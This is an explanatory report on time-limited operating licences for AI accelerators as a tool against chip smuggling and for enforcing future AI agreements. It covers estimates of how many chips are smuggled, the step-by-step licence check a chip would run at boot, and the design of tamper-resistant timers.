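# Time-limited operating licences for AI accelerators: checking a licence at boot against a trusted timer

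## What a time-limited operating licence is and why it has been proposed

A time-limited operating licence is a digitally signed file that permits one AI accelerator to run for a fixed period or for a fixed amount of work. An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The accelerator would check for a current licence when it starts and, in stronger designs, keep checking while it runs. If the licence ran out before a new one arrived, the chip would stop or slow down. The licensing authority, which holds the private key for signing licences, could be a government regulator, the manufacturer, or several parties who must act jointly.

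Researchers in AI policy and hardware security have published designs of this kind since January 2024, often under the name "offline licensing". No AI accelerator on sale is publicly known to work this way, so the evidence comes from paper designs and experience with related hardware. The proposals grew out of US export controls on advanced chips, which date from October 2022 and which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. Some backers also think governments may one day agree to limit AI development and would then need a way to enforce those limits.

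### One diverted server

In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers full of AI chips, worth roughly $40 million, into China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the suspects allegedly used shell companies and forged documents and declared Japan as the destination.

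Suppose each chip in one such server has a 30-day operating licence (an invented figure). A buyer in Japan imports the server lawfully and loads the licences on 1 March. On 10 March the buyer sells it to a broker, who ships it to Shanghai, where it still works on arrival because the licences have time left. They expire on 31 March, and the chips stop working. The new owner cannot create new licences without the authority's private key, and cannot copy them from a legitimate machine because each licence names the one chip it is for.

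However, nothing in this sequence detects the diversion. The buyer in Japan could keep requesting licences as if the server were still there, and forward the files to Shanghai. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) relies on random inspections to catch this. If an authority finds chips missing, it stops issuing licences for them. But inspectors can be fooled. For example, GZERO Media reports that US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China, and that the smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and removed labels and serial numbers with a hairdryer.

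Operating licences increase the number of lies needed to keep a smuggled accelerator running. If no licence is required, a smuggler who gets the machine past the exporter, customs and perhaps one inspection can use it for good. Monthly licences would require somebody to make a false application every month, and a single discovery would end the supply of licences.

### Export licences, off signals and location checks

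An operating licence is a file that the chip reads, whereas an export licence is a government's legal permission to ship a controlled item abroad, which a company obtains before the goods leave. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the operating licence as unrelated to export approval, but a policy can still link the two. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) suggests an early form of operating licence tied to the terms of an export licence, for shipments to places where diversion is likely. A breach of the export terms would then be a reason not to renew the operating licence.

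A remote off signal, or kill switch, has the opposite default. The chip runs until a message arrives that shuts it down.

A location check instead estimates where the chip is. In the method that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply shows much less, because congestion or an indirect route could have delayed it. Using several servers can narrow the area. The chip keeps running whatever the result, unless somebody acts on it. A licensing authority could do so by making licence renewal depend on a recent location check. Congress has shown more interest in location than in licences. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill,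 includes periodic location verification among the mechanisms it might require, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### Why permission that lapses

Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A smuggler can defeat a kill switch that depends on such a signal by unplugging a cable. Unplugging the cable doesn't help if permission lapses by default, because the chip stops unless the authority renews its permission. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle that halts a train when the driver lets go.

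The authority can revoke a chip's permission to operate simply by issuing it no more licences, without knowing where the chip is or how to reach it. The chip also needs no standing connection through which an outsider could send it commands. CNAS emphasises this and argues that on-chip governance requires no secret monitoring of users and no insecure "back doors". That is a fair description of the data traffic, but it does not settle whether a foreign buyer should accept a machine that a government can stop by withholding new licences. That question is more political than technical.

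Time-limited licences can stop honest owners from using their chips. If the network or the authority's servers fail, lawful chips run out of valid licences along with smuggled ones. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie treats both as real threats and proposes licences that last for days, key backups in several countries or regions, and emergency ways to deliver licences, including carrying them to the data centre on a storage device.

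Letting a licence lapse is a slower way to stop a chip than sending an off signal. An off signal can work as soon as it arrives, but a chip with 20 days left on its licence keeps running for 20 days, or longer if its owner has saved unused licences. Designers who choose expiring licences accept the delay because the method does not depend on reaching the chip.

### The components

The simplest designs put the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. An owner who could replace the firmware could delete the check. Secure boot prevents this by making the chip run only firmware signed by its manufacturer.

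Such a signature depends on a pair of keys. The manufacturer uses a private key to compute a signature from the exact contents of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file, and changing even one character of the file makes the check fail. Operating licences are signed the same way, but with the licensing authority's private key. The chip needs only the public key to check a licence, so an attacker who takes the chip apart won't find a key that can forge one.

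Secure boot alone would still accept old firmware that predates the licence check, because the manufacturer signed that version too. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the lowest firmware version number it may load, and that number can only increase.

These checks need to run somewhere the owner cannot easily interfere with. A security module is a small protected processor that examines firmware and licences and can stop the rest of the chip. A commentary by CNAS (2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on iPhones and MacBooks.

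The chip must also reject a genuine licence that it has already accepted, or one month's permission could be reused forever. One defence is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase and that survives loss of power. Each licence carries a serial number, and the chip records the highest one it has accepted and rejects any licence numbered at or below it. Designers can build the counter from one-time fuses, on-chip bits that can be written once and never restored, but the chip then needs enough fuses for its whole period of use. Petrie allows 2,000 fuses for one licence a day over five years, which is about 1,826 licences.

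The alternative is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a long random number, sends it to the authority, and accepts only a licence issued for that number. A copy of last month's licence won't work because it was issued for a different number. The chip doesn't need to keep a permanent record of old licences, but it must exchange messages with the authority at every renewal, whereas serial-numbered licences can be stored in a batch and used without further contact.

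Attestation sends information in the other direction. The chip reports details such as its identity and firmware version, and signs the report with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. An authority could ask for such a report before renewing a licence. Attestation does require the chip to hold a secret, however. In discussing location checks, O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted the key could load it into another chip and use that chip to respond from a different location.

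### Licence, meter and stop

Two publications from January 2024 combined these components for AI chips. The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has an up-to-date operating licence. It would block the chip if either check failed. CNAS compares the licence to the product key that unlocks proprietary software, except that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it periodically. The report's executive summary does not specify how often the licence would be renewed or what clock would time the renewals.

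The other publication, a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes the mechanism in more detail. The 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which Kulp co-wrote, sets out the RAND scheme in three parts: a licence that states how much the chip may do, a meter that records how much it has done, and a "throttling action" that follows when the allowance is used up.

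The RAND paper lists several units that a licence could meter: wall-clock time (ordinary calendar time), uptime (hours with the power on), energy drawn, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. The choice between wall-clock time and uptime matters for smuggling. If the server in the example above spends six weeks switched off in a container on its way to Shanghai, a licence for thirty days of wall-clock time expires before it arrives, while a licence for thirty days of uptime still has all thirty days left. Wall-clock time is therefore better for a licence meant to expire in transit, but it is much harder to implement because it needs a trusted timer. A trusted timer is a source of time that keeps going, or can re-establish itself, after a power cut, and that the owner cannot set back, stop or slow without detection. Petrie's 2024 firmware design counts clock cycles, which need no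 such timer but are not used up while the chip is switched off in a container.

Throttling can stop the chip completely or only limit it, for instance by capping memory transfers so that the chip remains usable for light work. Secure boot is already an extreme case of throttling, since a chip with inauthentic firmware does not start at all. O'Gara and colleagues leave the question of how an attacker might get around throttling on current chips to further research.

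CNAS notes that hardware operating licences are already in use in some commercial settings, and Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip. These cases show that a chip can tie its functions to a signed file, but they are little evidence of whether a determined owner could bypass the check. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case come to roughly $540,000 each, so the holder of a stopped server would have good reason to attack the check. CNAS acknowledges that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them for export control.

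### How much smuggling there is

Proponents most often cite smuggling as the reason for such licences. *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Washington barred exports to China of Nvidia's top-end Blackwell and Rubin chips and allowed sales of the older H200 under conditions.

The most carefully documented estimate of how many restricted chips get through comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

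Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first used indictments and press investigations of chips that were diverted from export or went missing, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that total up to account for undetected cases. The median assumption is that a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one sells. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the simulated draws, which it says raises the combined median and narrows the interval, so the true uncertainty may well be wider than the published range.

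The evidence also comes largely from two cases, the Super Micro affair and that of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which together make up about nine-tenths of the alleged volume in Epoch AI's table. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations in the database. The Megaspeed entry is based on the company having imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres, and the model includes the possibility that none of those missing chips went to China.

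Other estimates overlap with this one but confirm it only weakly, because they borrow from each other. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose resale method Epoch AI adapted, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). They also estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of China's training capacity, with a median of 10 percent (CNAS, 2025). Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds this gap consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found diverted chips in a six-month window of government records and considers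 its count almost certainly too low.

The highest estimate comes from the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis, who believe that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. They give no chip count. Tom's Hardware converts the power into 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s, both above Epoch AI's range. But the conversion assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also covers cooling and the rest of the server, the count is lower. The estimate may also include shipments from 2026. For now Epoch AI's figure is the better one to use, mainly because readers can check its assumptions.

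Even a perfect operating licence would not have blocked all of China's access to foreign computing power. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely "probably make up almost half" of the country's AI compute. The remote use is largely legal. An investor quoted in The Korea Times describes chips that sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". A licensing authority could refuse to renew the licences for such chips only if the law made the customer's identity a condition. Licences would also not cover most chips already in China. A firmware update could add a licence check to some existing models, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

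### Rules that do not exist yet

The second motive is longer-term. CNAS lists, among later uses of on-chip mechanisms, enforcing the terms of future international agreements on training and deploying large AI models. Petrie describes a more sudden use: if developers discovered very dangerous capabilities in a leading AI system, regulators could delay all new licences, and chips would stop working as their existing licences expired.

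That would place different demands on the scheme. To stop smuggling, one government can hold the key and refuse a minority of bad customers. Under an agreement between rivals, the chips belong to companies and states that acquired them lawfully, and none of them would want a competitor to hold the only key. Petrie therefore raises the option of a licence that is valid only if several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, sign it. The security would also have to be better. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on hardware for international AI governance, argues that the success of any such rules depends on an assurance that no credible effort to break them could succeed. A check that a state laboratory could defeat might still deter smugglers, but it would give a rival government little reason to hold back.

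The argument for acting early is that the mechanism has to be in the chips before the agreement is signed. Manufacturers are producing growing numbers of accelerators without it, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer development takes, the more of these ungoverned chips there will be. CNAS proposes that governments mandate the security features first and leave them unused until there is a rule to enforce.

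## The licence check at boot, step by step

In April 2024, Petrie published the first detailed public design for an operating-licence check on AI chips. He specified the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver in a firmware update, and called it an opinionated best guess. He reports no prototype. His licences allow a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's circuits, and contain no dates. A calendar version replaces the cycles with two dates and changes one of the tests.

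### From power-on to permission to compute

Secure boot comes first. On Nvidia's H100 a separate device, the CEC, checks the firmware before the main processor may start, according to the product brief that Petrie quotes. The licence check is part of the firmware, so it can begin only after the firmware has passed. In Petrie's design it has four steps:

1. The chip looks in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a licence that passes four tests. The device ID in the licence must match the chip's own. The licence ID must be higher than the highest one the chip has used. The allowance must be reasonable, for example not negative. The signature must be valid under the regulator's public key.
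2. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting more licences and refuses to compute until a valid one arrives.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts normal work.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie suggests keeping several licences in memory, so that a chip whose meter reaches zero can move straight on to the next one. In step 3, the chip records the licence as used before it starts work. O'Gara and colleagues warn, when discussing counters, that an attacker may time a power cut so that the chip fails to update its permanent storage. If the chip started work before recording the licence, an owner could cut the power in between and use the same licence again. In Petrie's order, a power cut between the two steps wastes the licence instead of letting the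 owner reuse it.

Checking a licence takes little computing. Petrie (2025) cites a signature-verification circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100. O'Gara and colleagues ask how a scheme could verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. Each chip verifies only its own licence, so verification doesn't slow down as a cluster grows, but getting the right licence file to every chip on time is harder.

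Petrie doesn't specify how the firmware would restrict the chip before step 3, and he notes that attackers may be able to disable whatever mechanism it uses. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes a protected "compliance processor" alongside each accelerator, which could serve as this mechanism. Program instructions would have to pass through the compliance processor before they could load on the accelerator, so a chip without a licence would have power but no program to run.

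### What each test prevents

Each of Petrie's tests deals with a different kind of cheating or error, and three of them depend on data that the owner must not be able to rewrite.

| Test | What it prevents | What the owner must not be able to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Forged or altered licences | The authority's public key |
| Matching device ID | One licence running many chips | The chip's device ID |
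| Licence ID higher than the last one used | Using a licence twice | The record of the highest ID used |
| Plausible allowance | Errors in issuing or reading a licence | Nothing beyond the firmware itself |

An owner who replaced the public key with his own could sign his own licences. Petrie's 2024 design keeps the key inside the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. Even if a regulator alone holds the key that signs licences, the manufacturer can still release firmware with a different public key or no licence check. Petrie's 2025 design instead fixes the public key in the chip's wiring at the factory. Firmware releases can't change it, but if the matching private key leaks, nobody can replace the public key unless the designers have built in a spare.

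The device ID must be readable, because the owner needs it to apply for a licence. If a chip has no unique ID, Petrie proposes generating a random one and storing it in secure memory.

The record of used licences is harder to protect because it has to change throughout the chip's life. If it is kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner with the right equipment can write to it directly. Having the chip sign the record doesn't solve the problem, because the owner could copy the signed record in January, let the chip update it in February, and then restore the January copy, whose signature is still genuine. A monotonic counter made of one-time fuses prevents this. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Monthly licences over five years would need 60 bits, which would probably fit, but weekly licences would need about 260, which might not. O'Gara and colleagues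 suggest that future chips could instead use standard flash memory inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply.

The licence file can sit in ordinary storage, although O'Gara and colleagues list licences among the things to keep in secure memory. An owner gains nothing by editing the file, which breaks its signature, or by deleting it, which stops his own chip.

The allowance test is needed even after the signature has been verified, because the authority can issue a faulty licence and the firmware can misread one. If a licence contained an allowance of −1 and the firmware read that field as a positive 64-bit number, the result would be about 1.8 × 10^19 clock cycles, or 18,000 times the allowance of 10^15 in Petrie's sample licence.

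### Adding a start date and an expiry date

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) examines how the people affected by an AI agent could jointly decide whether it may run. Each decision becomes a signed licence that names the model and sets a compute budget, a start time and an expiry time. The device halts when the budget runs out or the licence expires.

The sample licence and pseudocode below are illustrations and do not come from any published design. They continue the example of the server that a buyer in Japan resells to Shanghai.

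```
licence ID    14
device ID     7F3A-19C4-E802-5B6D
start         1 March 2027, 00:00 UTC
expiry        31 March 2027, 00:00 UTC
signature     9C41 E07B ...  (covers all the lines above)
```

```
after secure boot has passed:
    now = reading of the trusted timer
    if now is missing or implausible:
        stay locked, report a timer fault, wait for repair

    for each licence in storage:
        skip it unless its signature is valid under the authority's key
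        skip it unless its device ID matches this chip
        skip it unless its ID >= lowest_acceptable_ID
        skip it unless 0 < expiry - start <= 31 days
        skip it unless start <= now < expiry

        lowest_acceptable_ID = this licence's ID   (can only rise)
        stop_time = this licence's expiry
        unlock the chip and finish

    stay locked, report "no valid licence", wait for a new one
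```

The test on the licence ID differs from Petrie's. Under his rule, a chip that restarted on 10 March would reject licence 14 because it had already used that number. He chose this rule because his chip keeps no permanent record of how many cycles remain, so accepting the licence again would restore the full allowance. As a result, the owner loses any unused cycles whenever the chip powers off. A dated licence ends on 31 March however often the chip reads it, so the chip can accept the same number again and reject only lower ones.

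O'Gara and colleagues describe this looser test, in which the chip rejects any ID lower than the most recent one. That works for a dated licence. But if the licence grants a fixed amount of work, the rule taken literally would let an owner reload the latest licence after every restart and never run out.

The start date limits what an owner can gain by setting the timer back. If the licence had only an expiry date, an owner who set the timer to the year 2000 would have 27 years before it reached March 2027. With a start date of 1 March, the chip rejects any earlier reading, so one successful reset gains at most 30 days. The licence ID limits the gain further, because once the chip has accepted licence 15, for April, it rejects licence 14 even if the owner turns the timer back to March, and licence 15 is not yet valid then. The owner could still keep resetting the timer to the beginning of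 April, so the scheme depends on a timer that resists resetting.

Dates also make it less useful to hoard licences. Petrie's cycle licences never expire, so an owner could save them and keep running after the authority stopped issuing new ones. He suggests that the authority require a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its old licences, before granting more. A licence dated for March stops working in April without any such report, but an owner who already has the April and May licences can still use them in those months.

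O'Gara and colleagues also mention a deadline after which the chip may no longer activate a licence. Such a deadline is weaker than an expiry date, because a licence for 10^15 cycles with an activation deadline of 31 March could start on that day and run well into April.

The 31-day limit on the licence's length replaces Petrie's test for a plausible allowance. It would catch an official's typing error, such as 2072 instead of 2027.

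### The gap in a check that runs only at boot

Suppose the server reaches Shanghai on 18 March and the new owner switches it on two days later. The licences are valid until 31 March, so the chips pass every test and unlock. If the firmware reads the dates only at boot, the chips keep running after 31 March until somebody restarts them or the power fails. The owner can guard against power failures with backup batteries. A crashed training program needn't trigger another licence check either, because an operator can usually restart the program without restarting the chip.

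A boot-only check would still block a server that arrived after its licences had expired, and crashes and power cuts would gradually stop others by forcing them to reboot. But the authority could never give a date by which a chip would stop. Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem because its meter forces a new check when it reaches zero. A calendar licence needs some other way to make the chip recheck the date.

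With periodic rechecks, the security module compares the timer with the stored stop time at short intervals. If it checks once a minute, a chip can overrun its licence by a minute at most. Each check takes very little work because the module doesn't have to verify the signature again. The main danger, which Petrie raises for his own meter readings, is that attackers may find a way to use the chip that avoids the checks. He recommends tying the checks to operations that happen often and are hard to disable.

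An expiry interrupt is a timed signal that makes the processor drop its current task and run a different routine. The module schedules the interrupt when it accepts the licence, and the chip stops at the exact second of expiry. But an attacker who blocks that one signal, perhaps by disturbing the power supply at the right moment, faces no further check until the next restart. Rechecks let the module test the licence again a minute later, and they use so few resources that there is no good reason to rely on the interrupt alone.

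Forced restarts make the chip go through the same boot check more often. The module could restart the chip when the licence expires or after a fixed number of days. This suits a chip whose designers can add very little, and it also makes the chip load any waiting firmware update. But it is the most disruptive option for lawful users.

Rechecks, interrupts and restarts share the weakness that something has to act to stop the chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead makes the chip stop by default. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which controls an essential function, such as passing data in the right direction. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero at power-on, gains more only from a valid licence, and halts its function when the allowance runs out, so there is no stop signal for an attacker to block. The same idea could be applied to a calendar licence by having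 the security module re-enable the computing circuits every minute until the expiry date. Cutting the connection between the module and the circuits would then stop the chip rather than let it keep running.

### The effect on long training runs

A large training run usually spreads one model over thousands of chips, which exchange results after every step. If one chip stops, the others have to wait. Operators therefore save the run's state at intervals, in files called checkpoints, and return to the latest one after a failure.

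Rechecks and interrupts need not disturb such a run. If licence 15 is already in storage when licence 14 expires, the module repeats the tests, accepts the new licence and moves the stop time forward while the chip keeps working. Starting licence 15 a few days before licence 14 ends keeps a small timer error from leaving a gap. Chandra and colleagues also separate the slow process that issues licences from the fast local one that enforces them, and insist that no running computation should depend on reaching the authority.

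A single failed renewal can interrupt a run that uses thousands of chips. If a run uses 10,000 chips and each renewal independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, an average of ten chips would have no licence at the changeover, and the chance that all 10,000 had one would be about one in 22,000. For the whole run to have a 99 percent chance of continuing, the failure rate per chip would have to be about one in a million. No operator could count on that from a single delivery on the last day, so new licences have to arrive early enough for the operator to notice missing ones and request them again.

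Forced restarts interrupt the run even when every licence arrives. If each of the 10,000 chips restarted every 30 days on its own schedule, a chip would restart every 4.3 minutes on average, and the run would make hardly any progress. All the chips would therefore have to restart together, just after a checkpoint. If it takes half an hour to stop the run, restart the chips and reload the checkpoint, each restart loses 5,000 chip-hours. A monthly restart would take 0.07 percent of the running time, which an operator would barely notice, and a daily restart would take 2.1 percent. An unannounced restart would lose more time, because the chips would also have to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint.

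Forced restarts also work poorly with both of Petrie's designs. In the 2024 version, each restart discards the unused part of a licence. In the 2025 version, each restart resets the allowance to zero, so the chip can't work again until it gets a new reply from the authority. For a calendar licence, rechecks backed by an interrupt look better than restarts in nearly every respect. Restarts make sense mainly as a stopgap for chips that support no other method.

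### Halting or slowing the chip

Petrie's designs stop a chip whose licence has run out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences as part of an international "pause button" for AI development, and under its proposal an expired licence could trigger either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown. In the RAND scheme, the chip drops to 1 percent of its computing performance, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

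At 1 percent of normal speed, a training run that normally takes 30 days would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. An owner could make up for this with more chips, but would need 100 to do the work of one. If all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, ran at 1 percent, together they would match 6,600 H100s. Their owners would still have to house and power all the chips. So a slowdown this large removes most of the value of smuggling, provided it stays in place.

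A slowdown may be harder to enforce than a halt. A slowed chip still runs programs, so an attacker can experiment on it and immediately measure whether a change has made it faster. If the chip limits only one resource, the owner can also look for work that hardly uses it. For example, a limit on memory transfers has little effect on calculations that do a lot of arithmetic on little data.

For a scheme aimed at smuggling, the better choice seems to be a halt that stops the arithmetic circuits but leaves the memory readable. When an honest owner's licence runs out by accident, the chip's memory may contain hours of unsaved training results. A halt that blocks access to the memory destroys them, whereas a slowed chip can still copy them out, run diagnostics and load a new licence. A halt that leaves the memory readable could allow the same recovery without giving the owner any computation.

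The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists a milder option, which requires a current licence only for computations within a certain range of sizes. A lapsed licence would then not affect a university running small experiments. But the chip would have to determine the size of each computation, even one spread across thousands of other chips. An owner could also try to pass off one large job as many small ones. A check against a date avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what the chip is doing.

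Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause followed by a review with due process, rather than an instant kill switch. They argue that companies would not adopt a mechanism with an instant kill switch, and that such a halt would be open to manipulation. For a chip with an operating licence, this could mean warnings in the days before expiry, a halt that preserves the contents of memory, and a way to resume from the same point once a licence arrives. Letting the chip keep running after expiry would be a bigger concession, because a smuggler would get the extra time too.

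None of these ways of stopping a chip is ready for use against a determined owner. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale and puts both built-in off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### When the timer reading is missing or implausible

A calendar check relies on the timer reading, so the chip has to stay locked when that reading is missing. If it ran normally instead, the easiest way to defeat the licence would be to remove the clock's battery. Batteries also fail without tampering, so the locked chip should still accept messages, which lets the authority restore the time with a signed reply to a fresh nonce. An owner whose battery has failed then loses some hours of work but can use the chip again.

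The module can tell that a reading is wrong if it is earlier than the firmware's release date or the last time the chip saved. A stopped or slowed timer is harder to detect because each reading looks reasonable by itself, but the module can compare the timer with other clocks. Petrie notes that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks whose readings could reveal tampering if they disagree. For example, if the timer has advanced ten minutes while the processor has completed an hour's worth of cycles, one of the two is wrong.

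O'Gara and colleagues suggest the harshest published response, in which an anomaly in the sensors that calibrate the clock could make the chip delete its private keys for licensing or identification. An attacker would then get only one attempt. But a chip without its identification key can no longer prove its identity to the authority, and a faulty temperature sensor could trigger the same deletion. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, even rare false alarms would regularly destroy expensive hardware.

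Petrie proposes a milder penalty for his usage meter. When two readings disagree, the chip discards what remains of the current licence. He considers some destructive consequence necessary, which makes sense because an attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying until something works. In the calendar version, the module could get the same result by raising the lowest acceptable licence ID by one. Licence 14 would stop working at once, and the owner would have to apply for licence 15. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would have to make one extra application, while an attacker would have to make one after every failed attempt, and the authority would see an unusual number of early requests for the same chip.

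A timer that jumps forward needs different treatment. If a fault sets it to 2090, the licence appears to have expired and the chip stops, which hurts only the owner. But if the module also saves 2090 as the latest recorded time, it will reject every correct reading afterwards as a step backwards, and the chip will stay locked for 63 years. An attacker who could disturb the timers in a competitor's data centre could use this to disable its chips without tampering with any licences. The chip therefore needs a way to override the saved time, such as accepting a correction signed by the authority even when it moves the date back.

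## Keeping trustworthy time inside an accelerator module

A chip can check a licence's signature by calculation, using only the licence file and the authority's public key, but it cannot calculate today's date. It measures time by counting the ticks of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a steady rate, and the count gives the right date only if the chip had the right date when it started counting.

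An ordinary chip loses its count of time when the power goes off. After a restart it could get the time from the host computer, the general-purpose machine that manages the accelerators in a server, but the owner can set that computer's clock to any date. The owner also controls the accelerator's power supply and can reach its oscillator. The timer for an operating licence therefore has to resist tampering by the machine's owner, while most computer clocks need protection only against faults and outsiders.

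An owner who can block an off signal can also keep the correct date from the chip, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches it, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A licence therefore lapses on time only if the module can measure time by itself or stays locked until it receives a date it can verify.

### A clock with its own battery

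A real-time clock keeps counting on battery power while the main power is off, and no other source of time can track that period without outside help. If the accelerators in the smuggled server had protected real-time clocks, their licences would expire on 31 March whether the server was running, in a warehouse or at sea.

The clock does not have to be especially accurate. An error of 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for a cheap quartz crystal, adds up to about 52 seconds over 30 days, or about 53 minutes over five years without correction. To get one extra day out of a 30-day licence, an owner would have to slow the clock by about 3.2 percent, which is 1,600 times that error. Designers can therefore ignore drift and concentrate on stopping anyone from changing the clock's rate by several percent, halting it or setting it back.

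O'Gara and colleagues suggest building the clock as a secure counter whose rate the chip continuously corrects for temperature and pressure. They leave open how to stop an owner from making the counter run slow or fast by changing those conditions or interfering with the power supply. The sensors used to correct the counter's rate can also detect unusual conditions, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) note in *Interim Report* that AI chips can get hot enough to change the calibration of tamper sensors. A limit tight enough to catch every suspicious change in temperature might also be triggered by an ordinary cooling fault.

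The clock in that report belongs to a design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which seals an accelerator and a small security processor in one tamper-resistant enclosure. The enclosure already needs a battery so that its sensors work when the main power is off, and under the report's design the same battery and sensors would also protect the clock. *Memo* (2024), a shorter outline of flexHEG, requires tamper detection to cover the clock and calls for resistance to attacks aimed specifically at it. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) include accurate timekeeping among 25 design goals and want the security processor to have a reliable real-time clock.

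Sharing a battery with the sensors would drain it faster, though. To illustrate with invented currents, a clock that draws one microampere could run for 25 years on a 220 milliampere-hour coin cell. If the sensors raised the total to 50 microamperes, the same cell would be flat in six months. The battery's life therefore depends mostly on what else it has to power. O'Gara and colleagues want the battery to last through reboots, shipping and time on the shelf, and they suggest research into powering chips during shipment, much as hauliers keep frozen goods cold.

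A battery outside the enclosure saves space and is easier to replace, as the interim report observes, but the owner can disconnect it. O'Gara and colleagues propose using two batteries. A large one outside the enclosure supplies most of the power, and if somebody removes it, a smaller one inside triggers a protective response after a delay long enough for maintenance. Capacitors could detect when a battery is nearly empty, so the response still happens if the charge runs out sooner than expected.

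The flexHEG designs respond severely to a complete loss of power because sensors without power can't detect somebody opening the enclosure. In the interim report's design, losing power triggers the tamper response, which permanently disables the accelerator. The memo suggests a circuit that needs power to hold back a destructive charge, so the chip destroys itself when the power runs out.

Protecting the clock does not require destroying anything, because a chip that loses the date can stay locked until the authority restores it. If one battery in 1,000 failed each year, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would lose ten a year under the destructive rule, but would only make ten extra applications to the authority under the milder one. Designers who only want licences to expire should choose the milder rule, unless they think owners will use the loss of power to break into the enclosure.

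O'Gara and colleagues also recommend research into enclosures that need no battery. The chip would derive a secret key from physical measurements of its enclosure, so damage would change the measurements and destroy the key. This would protect the chip's secrets while the power was off, but no clock inside the enclosure would be running.

### Counting time only while the power is on

The trusted platform module, or TPM, shows what a timer can do without assuming a battery. It is a small security chip found in many PCs and servers, where it stores keys and records how the machine started. The manual page for tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, a command that reads the TPM's timers, lists five values:

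- "Time" is the number of milliseconds since the TPM last powered on.
- "Clock" is the total powered time since somebody last cleared the TPM.
- Two counts record how often it has reset and restarted.
- A "safe" flag tells software whether it can rely on the clock never having shown a later value.

At power-on, the TPM code in Android's source repository resets the first timer to zero, reloads saved data from non-volatile memory, and marks the clock as not safe if the previous session ended without an orderly shutdown. In that case, the clock may restart from a value it had already passed. The code in the Trusted Computing Group's standard, *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), rejects any attempt to set the clock to less than its current value, so software with the right authorisation can move the clock forward but not back.

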